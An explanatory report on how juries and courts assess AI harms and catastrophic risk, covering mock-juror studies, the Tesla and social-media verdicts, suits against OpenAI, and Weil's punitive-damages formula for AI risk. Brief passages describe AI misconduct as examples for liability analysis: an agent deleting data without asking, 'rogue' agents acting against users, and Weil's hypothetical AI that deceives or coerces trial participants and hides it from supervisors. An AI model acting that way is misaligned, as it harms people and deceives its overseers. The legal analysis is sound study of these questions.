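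Describing the alternative ending could backfire when nothing has happened, because the alternative is then the catastrophe. After a flood, by contrast, the alternative is a dry season, which makes the flood look less inevitable. Groebe's students became harsher after imagining the worst damage. In Strohmaier and colleagues' second experiment, specialists who only imagined the bankruptcy held the chief executive about as responsible as those who believed it had occurred (3.28 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale). The defence would do better to go through the steps required for a national failure and show where the sequence would probably stop.

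Expert estimates are the remedy that best carries over to AI catastrophe cases, because they give jurors the probability they lack. But the expert in Kneer and Skoczeń's study gave a probability of a familiar size, so participants who answered 10% instead of 5% only doubled the risk. If an expert puts the chance of a national failure at 1 in 100,000 and a juror settles on 1%, because that is the smallest chance that feels like a real possibility, the juror has multiplied the expert's estimate by 1,000. Experts are also likely to disagree by large factors about a disaster with no precedent.

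Splitting the trial could keep the frightening scenario away from jurors while they decide whether the developer was careless about the town's pumps. But negligence depends on the harm a careful developer would have foreseen. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and would prevent both local outages and a national failure. The expected loss from local outages is $50,000 a year, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $100 billion national failure adds $1 million. A jury that hears only about local outages would find that the safeguard wasn't worth its cost, but the Hand formula requires it once the national failure is included.

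## How have jurors judged harm done by AI and other digital products?

The experiments on hindsight, probability and punishment mostly involved bridges, trains, cars and farms. Since 2020, researchers have also asked people to judge harm involving an AI system, and American juries have ruled against Tesla, Meta and Google over the design of their products. The newer experiments are mainly about who should be held responsible for a harm, and much less about how jurors weigh its probability. An AI trial will raise both questions, because the developer will rarely be the only party that could have prevented the harm.

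### Doctors who follow or override AI advice

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from using AI, because a doctor who followed its advice to depart from standard care would be easier to sue. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether jurors would judge doctors this way. In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a far higher one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

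In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with new American participants and added two German groups, one of laypeople and one of hospital physicians. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often decides the case, so the physicians stood in for these experts.

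| AI's recommendation and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Higher dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Higher dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published figure for German physicians in the second row is 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

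In 2020, doctors who followed the AI scored an average of 1.22 points higher than doctors who overrode it, and doctors who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than those who gave the unusual one. American participants therefore cared about both, but gave more weight to whether the doctor had followed the AI. In 2023, the gaps were only 0.42 and 0.29 points. Following the AI still mattered more than giving the standard dose, but the penalty for overriding the AI had shrunk to about a third of its 2020 size, so its current size is uncertain.

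Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, nearly all for failing comprehension questions, which left groups of 284 to 401 people. The results held when the researchers included everyone, which matters because uneven losses like these can make groups less comparable.

Hindsight may explain part of the penalty. If the doctor overrode the AI and the patient got worse, participants could infer that the AI had been right. They could also infer that the AI had been wrong if the doctor followed it, but then the doctor at least had support for the decision. Because every version ended in harm, neither experiment shows how people would have rated the same decisions before knowing the outcome.

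The German physicians gave higher ratings than either lay group in 2023 in all four versions. Their expertise may have made them more aware of how uncertain treatment is, or they may have sympathised with a colleague.

### An alert that somebody ignored

Radiology offers a closer parallel to a safety warning. In a 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when an AI system had spotted the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist in that situation. Penn State, describing the same team's work, notes that mock jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

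Like the engineer's memo in Viscusi's car experiment, an ignored AI alert can prove that the defendant had a warning. But how informative the alert was depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose that 2% of scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 scans, it will flag 18 of the 20 with a bleed and 98 of the 980 without one. Only 18 of its 116 alerts, or about 16%, will be correct, but a juror who hears about one correct alert doesn't see the 98 false ones.

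The researchers tested a remedy for this by telling participants how often the AI made mistakes. Those participants judged the radiologist less severely, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This suggests that lay people can use statistics in a defendant's favour even when they know that a patient suffered. But the statistics described errors that happen regularly, and a developer defending a one-in-a-million estimate couldn't offer jurors a comparable record.

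In a 2026 follow-up, nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 75% of one group faulted a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% of the other group when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. With about 150 jurors in each group, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

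These results suggest that a second safety review might protect an AI developer even if the review missed the danger. But if the developer's own monitoring software had raised an alarm that staff dismissed, jurors would probably treat the dismissal as serious carelessness unless they also learned how often its alarms were false. Both predictions extrapolate from experiments about individual doctors to companies, which jurors may treat less sympathetically.

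### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

The defendant in the medical experiments was always a doctor. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, let participants blame the AI itself. They recruited 199 Americans online, and each person judged two of four stories:

- A scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with kidney problems follows a chatbot's weight-loss plan that a friend passed on to him.
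- An AI system reveals an unpublished manuscript after an editor uses it for work on the text.
- An AI system deletes important business data without checking with anyone first.

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so more often in the manuscript and data-loss stories (just under 40% of answers in each) than in the other two.

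An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a defendant or pay anyone. Nguyen and colleagues told participants this and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. If the company answered for its system as an employer usually answers for an employee, it would have taken the whole share.

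Much of that was arithmetic. Suppose a participant first gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Scaling the first three up to total 100% without the AI gives about 12%, 47% and 41%, so each share rises even though the participant's view of who behaved worse has not changed. One person who began with those figures ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell. If the loss was $100,000 and the law reduced compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, this revision would cut the victim's entitlement from $90,000 to $75,000.

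After allowing for the rescaling, Nguyen and colleagues still found that blame shifted to the victim or user in 27% of answers. That figure probably includes some random variation, since people often give slightly different numbers when they answer the same question twice. The experiment had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list to measure this variation.

Participants also put a lot of blame on the victims. In the data-loss story, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, and once the AI was removed from the list of parties to blame, participants gave him 41% of the fault on average. A jury could also blame a water utility that ignored a developer's warning to keep a manual backup for its pumps. In many states, the developer would then pay only part of the loss, so the verdict would give it less reason to invest in safety than paying for the full loss would.

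Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust their findings of fault to get the victim paid. Some states deny all compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. In others, a defendant who is at least 51% at fault may have to pay the other defendants' shares too. Participants learned one of these rules, or another with a similar cut-off, and a calculator showed them the financial result of each allocation. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned rules without one. Across all the rules, the estimated shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

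The few participants who moved the victim's fault across the cut-off for compensation did not mention the money. One lowered it from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Jaeger's participants had also given unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. The experiment can't show what twelve jurors would do if one of them pointed out the cut-off during deliberation.

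A juror's general view of AI had little detectable influence. People who saw the AI systems they used every day as more capable of planning, or of feeling, blamed the AI only slightly more, and both correlations (0.12 and 0.11) could be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues' results also held after they adjusted for attitudes towards AI. Views about companies may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of people who claimed to be injured. None of these studies measured fear of an AI catastrophe, the attitude most likely to affect how a juror hears evidence about one.

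### The Tesla verdict

Studies of self-driving cars conflict on whether people blame the machine less than a human driver. In a 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and others, summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes. Another team found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. Lima and colleagues, who studied blame and payment separately, found that people held both the developer and the user of a machine responsible for the harm it caused, but expected the developer to pay more.

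A federal jury in Miami reached a similar result in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he was bending down to look for his phone, the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

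The jury put two-thirds of the fault elsewhere but still imposed one of the harshest kinds of punishment available in a civil case. The two findings can be consistent, because the driver may have caused most of the accident by looking for his phone at that speed, while the company's decisions about the product still seemed reckless. But the verdict doesn't show how likely the jurors thought such a crash was beforehand, or whether they considered the accidents that Autopilot may have prevented.

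The punitive award was about 4.7 times the compensation, well below the 9:1 limit that the Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm*. Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argue that Florida law requires that limit and that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

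### The verdicts on social media design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing social media platforms that harm young people, as Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) reports. The plaintiff had used social media compulsively as a small child and later suffered from depression and anxiety. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% to Meta and 30% to Google. After finding that both companies had acted with malice, it added $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against Google's YouTube.

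This trial was far longer than any experiment. It lasted almost seven weeks, and the jury reached its verdict on its ninth day of deliberation, according to the Daily Journal. The jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence.

The outrage model, in which awards rise with the size of the company, predicts larger awards here, since Meta and Google each have annual capital spending of more than $100 billion. Yet these jurors, who had just found malice, set punitive damages about equal to compensation, almost as if the Exxon ruling had applied to them. The Tesla jury awarded about 14 times as much in compensation and 67 times as much in punitive damages. The death in the Tesla case must explain some of that difference, and two verdicts on such different facts can't show how erratic juries are.

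The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The state itself brought that case, and the far larger sum fits the broader scope of a state's suit. A state can sue over a company's treatment of the public, while the woman in Los Angeles could recover only for her own injuries.

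The trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies had appealed by mid-July. The case was the first of several bellwether trials, in which courts try a few representative cases to help the parties value the rest. There are thousands of similar suits, and in August lawyers were arguing over whether to combine the second and third trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. If the judge keeps them separate, different juries will hear overlapping evidence about the same companies. Their verdicts would be a better test of how consistent real juries are than anything from the Tesla case, although the plaintiffs' injuries will still differ.

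### The cases against OpenAI

Lawsuits over chatbots had not advanced as far by December 2026. San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman is overseeing 33 coordinated suits that mostly accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Several families say ChatGPT encouraged a relative to self-harm or die by suicide. In August, Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

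A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability. If it is a service, as OpenAI says, they would have to prove negligence, and how probable the harm looked beforehand would matter much more. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles the question there by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products released from 9 December 2026.

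OpenAI has made foreseeability its defence in another case. A woman is suing the company in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

If a jury hears a case like this, it may have a saved conversation showing exactly what the user typed and how the chatbot replied before the harm. The drawbridge jurors had no such record. The conversation would remove any doubt about what information the company held, but jurors would still be subject to hindsight because they would read each ambiguous message knowing that harm followed. To judge whether the company should have intervened, they would also need to know how many other users had typed similar things and harmed nobody.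 Expert evidence on that rate would serve the same purpose as the AI error rates in the radiology experiment.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general also raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

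The state suits come closest to a case about a catastrophe that has not happened. A claim about misleading safety promises depends on what the company told the public, so a state may be able to sue before the worst danger has injured anyone. A jury could then find against a developer by comparing its public statements with its internal records, without estimating the probability of a disaster. That would be easier for jurors, but the penalty would not necessarily reflect the expected harm.

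The private cases and the experiments all concern injuries that have already happened to particular people. The doctor's patient got worse in every version, and the harms in Nguyen and colleagues' stories were everyday. None of these researchers asked participants to judge a far larger disaster that an AI system had made possible but not caused. Real jurors may not hear about such disasters either. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, a civil jury trial in April 2026, the judge barred an AI expert from discussing extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

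## Will a jury be allowed to hear about a catastrophe that has not happened?

The judge in *Musk v. OpenAI* refused to let an expert discuss extinction, but that case was about a nonprofit's mission, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a jury could hear such testimony in a lawsuit over an AI accident. That would depend on what the plaintiff has to prove and how the expert estimated the risk.

### Three tests for the evidence

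In US federal courts, evidence must first be relevant, which means it must make some fact that matters to the case more or less likely. State courts hear most injury suits, and most states have similar rules.

The type of claim determines which facts matter. Suppose again that an AI agent stops one town's water pumps, a restaurant owner sues the developer, and an expert offers to testify about a nationwide failure. Under strict liability, as courts apply it to blasting, that testimony would be irrelevant because the owner has to prove only that the agent caused the loss. It would also be irrelevant to compensation, since the restaurant lost just one day's trade. It would be relevant to a negligence claim, because a careful developer would have considered all the harm it could foresee when choosing safeguards.

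Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" favours admission. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial only if it tempts jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as fear, and not merely because it hurts the defendant.

Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must also show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), which arose from the Bendectin litigation, the Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it.

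An estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe does badly on that list because nobody knows how often such estimates are wrong. But the list is only a guide, and an expert could do better by splitting the disaster into steps, some of which can be tested. If the disaster is a country losing its water supply, for example, a laboratory can measure how often an agent exploits a known flaw in simulated pump software, though not how often the whole disaster would occur.

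### What the jurors in *Musk v. OpenAI* heard

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose by turning it into a moneymaking business. One of his expert witnesses was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years.

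OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell. In its motion, the company called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of a double standard because Altman and Russell had signed the same warning about extinction.

At a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk of such a disaster at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. Those rates add up to a risk of about 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers said Russell had only cited estimates by industry leaders.

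On 25 March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed Russell to testify that AI is transformative, that it carries substantial risks of misuse and malfunction unless people learn to control it better, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway (*Pretrial Order No. 2*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

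Gonzalez Rogers rejected the fourth opinion for two reasons. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on other people's claims. Also, to the extent that the opinion relied on those unsupported figures, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value. She disagreed with OpenAI's argument that all of Russell's opinions were irrelevant, because jurors could consider AI's dangers when deciding whether the company had broken its charitable commitments.

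In the same order, she admitted a different estimate that had no established method behind it. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. He based this range on four factors, including Musk's share of the early funding and the stake the founders had once proposed for him. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had used no accepted methodology and had picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the facts were unusual, and that jurors could consider his choice of factors when deciding how much to trust him.

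An AI expert who builds an estimate from stated factors and defends it as their own would therefore have a better argument than Russell had. The comparison is limited, because a startup's value can eventually be checked against what investors pay for it, and an estimate of catastrophic risk is more likely to frighten jurors than a company's valuation is.

Whether jurors hear an estimate also depends on who made it. The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements made outside court, but a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. If a developer's risk report estimated the probability of a catastrophe, a plaintiff could offer that estimate without the hearsay problem that outside estimates raise. The developer would have to rely on Rule 403 to keep it out.

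Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jurors came in, arguing that "we all could die because of AI". Gonzalez Rogers replied that this was not a trial about AI's safety risks, though a federal court might hold one some day, NTD reported. She also said that Musk was building his own AI company "in the exact same space", the Associated Press reported.

The jury still heard some talk of disaster. Musk had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone" while explaining why he had wanted an alternative to Google. That explanation could help jurors understand his motives whether or not the prediction was right. When Russell testified on 4 May, he listed dangers including discrimination, job losses, misinformation and psychosis among chatbot users. He also said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

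So the jurors heard a blunt warning from a party to the lawsuit, but no expert estimate that OpenAI's lawyers could challenge. That is an awkward result for a judge worried about frightening jurors, because the research on vivid evidence gives little reason to think that a percentage would have alarmed them more than the prospect of everyone dying.

The warnings probably had no effect on the outcome. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. They were an advisory jury, which a court can use on claims that the judge must decide. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the case, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal.

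In a negligence suit over an AI accident, a sound estimate of the larger danger would have much more value as proof, because the jury would have to decide whether the developer took enough care against it. The estimate would frighten jurors just as much, so the Rule 403 balance would shift towards admission. The objection to borrowed probabilities would remain. A developer could also weaken its own position by telling jurors that a system could never cause serious harm, since Gonzalez Rogers allowed either side to seek reconsideration if the other "opens the door" to excluded evidence.

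### Compensation for a harm that may never come

People exposed to toxic chemicals have often sued before falling ill. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993), four people living beside a landfill in California learned that carcinogens from a tyre factory had contaminated their wells. None of them had cancer, but the trial judge awarded them $800,000 for their fear of developing it.

California's Supreme Court rejected the standard behind that award. It held that a person with no physical injury can ordinarily recover for fear of cancer only if reliable medical or scientific opinion shows that the exposure will more likely than not cause the disease. A 45% risk would not be enough. The court relaxed this requirement when the defendant acted with malice, fraud or oppression, but even then the fear must be reasonable and the actual risk significant.

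One of the court's concerns was that almost everyone comes into contact with carcinogens, so a looser rule could produce an enormous number of claims. A threat to a whole country raises the same concern in an extreme form. Anyone who drinks tap water could claim to fear a national failure of the pumps, and a 1-in-100,000 risk is far below 50%.

The same court did, however, let plaintiffs recover the cost of medical check-ups without proving that they would probably get cancer, if the exposure made the monitoring reasonably necessary. The risk had already caused that expense. A water utility that had to inspect its software after the outage in another town might make a similar claim. But courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could defeat both the utility's claim and the restaurant owner's.

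Illinois lets plaintiffs recover for the risk of a future injury. In *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), a woman had a catheter fragment lodged in her heart. The state's Supreme Court held that she could recover for future injuries that were not reasonably certain, as long as the award reflected their probability. On that approach, the award for a 10% chance of a $500,000 injury would be $50,000.

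A catastrophe case would need a similar calculation, and this one shows that courts can ask jurors to put a dollar value on a probability. But the woman already had the fragment in her body, and her risk was large enough for one person to sue over. The national failure's expected cost of $1 million, divided among 340 million people, is about 0.3 cents each, so individual claims for increased risk will not make a developer pay for a danger spread so widely.

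### The lawsuit against the particle collider

If a disaster would leave nobody to compensate, it makes sense to sue before it happens. People who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole did this in several courts. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, used their lawsuits to examine how a judge should handle a small chance of total destruction.

In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), two men without a lawyer asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the collider project. The collider belongs to CERN, a European research organisation, so they sued the US government for helping to fund it without preparing an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the government's involvement was too small for the environmental law to apply. She wrote that the scientific debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested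 that it belonged in politics. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm did not give the plaintiffs standing, the right to bring the suit.

Neither court decided whether the collider was safe. A Swiss court had also dismissed a case without deciding that question, because a treaty protects CERN from lawsuits there.

Johnson asks whether a court could stop an activity simply because it is unreasonably dangerous. American courts seldom do. Negligence law requires an injury, so someone who drives carelessly all day and hits nobody is not liable for negligence. People who want protection from future danger also usually go to a regulator or the police.

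There are exceptions. A federal court blocked a plan to put a homeless shelter next to a psychiatric hospital because the shelter would have endangered the patients. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop blasting that had damaged a neighbour's property, but invited the neighbour to apply again with better evidence of the danger. Johnson concludes that courts have the power to act against a mere risk, though they rarely use it.

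A judge normally decides whether to order a stop to a dangerous activity, because the constitutional right to a civil jury mainly covers claims for money. A plaintiff who sues early enough to prevent a catastrophe may therefore present the evidence to a judge but never to a jury.

Johnson points out that judges in a case against the collider would have had no experts without a personal stake, because everyone who understood the physics had either a career in the field or a fear of being killed. He proposes that a judge who cannot check the science examine how the experts might have gone wrong. The theory behind their assurances could be defective, their calculations could contain mistakes, or they could have been biased by their interests or too ready to believe good news.

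The possibility of error can matter more than the risk that the experts calculate. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. A judge thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is fatally flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is

(0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.001 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000.

That is about 100 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument about the collider.

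The 1-in-10,000 figure is the weak point, because a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't show that the machine is dangerous. A judge who chose 1 in 10 million instead would get an overall risk barely higher than the reported one. Johnson's questions are more useful for deciding how much to trust an expert than for producing a new number. They also apply to people who give warnings. Jurors could ask whether Russell's years of campaigning had affected his judgment, just as they could ask whether a developer's scientists wanted to launch their product.

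Johnson also reports that the CERN physicist John Ellis said in a talk that the best way to end the argument was to get the collider working. Johnson replies that the feared black hole could grow unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time, so an uneventful start would prove little. An AI developer may similarly cite months of operation without a disaster, which is good evidence against frequent failures but much weaker against rare ones. If an agent completes a million independent tasks without a serious failure, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 3 in a million.

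### The cost of keeping the evidence out

The best reason to exclude evidence of a possible catastrophe is that the jurors would be among its victims. Courts generally forbid lawyers to ask jurors to imagine themselves in the plaintiff's place, because people should not judge cases in which they have a stake. In a case about a national failure of the water supply, jurors would imagine themselves as victims without being asked. A long dispute between experts about the end of civilisation could also distract jurors from the smaller questions they have to answer, such as whether a particular safeguard would have kept one town's pumps running.

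But if the court excludes evidence of the national failure, jurors will in effect value that failure at zero, and may excuse a developer for leaving out a safeguard that the Hand formula requires, as in the earlier example of a split trial. Proposals such as Gabriel Weil's, which would use punitive damages to make developers pay for uninsurable risks, depend even more on this evidence, because the risk would determine the size of the award.

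A judge can admit some evidence about a possible catastrophe and exclude the rest. For example, the judge could let an expert give an estimate of the risk and explain the steps behind it, but exclude a film of cities without water. The judge could also appoint a neutral expert, or tell jurors to use the estimate only to decide how much care the developer owed. Nobody has tested whether these measures would help jurors handle a catastrophic risk better.

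None of these measures would help a plaintiff who cannot satisfy Rule 702. The risk of a catastrophe is hardest to estimate reliably when one has never happened, and the developer may control the tests that could produce better evidence. If the developer never ran those tests, the lack of research could help keep evidence of the risk from the jury.

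## What would AI liability proposals ask a jury to estimate?

If a judge lets the jury hear an estimate of the risk of a national failure, the jurors still need a way to turn that estimate into money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, offers the most detailed proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate, because the award would bankrupt the company or there would be no working court to make it.

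An example in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows why ordinary liability deters such disasters poorly. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability | Cost plus all expected harm |
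|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. But the developer can never pay more than its $5 billion, so the basic programme costs it least.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would work better here, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. By his own figures, though, this depends on how much care the jury requires. If the jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer should adopt it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If the jury would insist on the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

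*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging a company for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, in a smaller case that the company can afford to lose. In its hypothetical example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

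### The formula

The general rule appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

- N is the expected uninsurable harm. For each catastrophe that the developer's conduct made possible, the jury multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, then adds up the results.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
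- CT is the total compensable harm from the system, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If a precaution that halves the expected injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

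The elasticities direct more money to injuries whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose that the AI agent that stopped one town's water pumps also made mistakes in other customers' invoices. The outage and the invoice errors each cost people $5 million, so CT is $10 million. The elasticity is 1 for the outage and 0.2 for the invoices, which gives an average of 0.6. The chance of a $100 billion national failure was 1 in 100,000, so N is $1 million. The restaurant owner, who lost $5,000, would receive

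$1,000,000 × (5,000 / 10,000,000) × (1 / 0.6) ≈ $833.

Someone who lost $5,000 through a wrong invoice would receive $167 in punitive damages. If everyone sued, these awards would total $1 million, which is N. The elasticities therefore determine each plaintiff's share of N but don't change the total. If the agent had made only invoice errors, the developer would still owe the full $1 million under the formula, although those errors provide little evidence about a national failure.

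### From one in a million to one in a hundred

The next table changes only the probability of the national failure.

| Chance of national failure | N | Restaurant owner's punitive damages | Multiple of the $5,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $83 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $833 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $8,333 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $83,333 | 17 |
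| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $833,333 | 167 |

The award grows ten-thousandfold from the first row to the last, in proportion to the probability. An ordinary negligence verdict is much less sensitive to the probability. If a safeguard costing $200,000 would have prevented the national failure, the Hand formula requires it whenever the probability is above 1 in 500,000. A juror who thinks the chance was 1 in 100,000 and a juror who thinks it was 1 in 100 would both find the developer negligent for omitting it, but their punitive awards under Weil's formula would differ by a factor of 1,000.

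The size of the loss can matter even more. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil accepts US regulators' value of about $10 million per life. At that value, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would make N $80 billion. Weil also says that liability policies currently top out at around $10 billion. An extinction risk of 1 in 8 million would reach that limit. Weil grants that a punitive award would be too big to collect if the risk were around 50%, but on these figures collecting becomes difficult at far smaller risks.

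Existing law could instead value the loss from human extinction at zero. In almost every state, a wrongful death claim covers what the survivors lost but not what life was worth to the person who died, and a quick extinction would leave no survivors. Weil doesn't expect a court to reach that result, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

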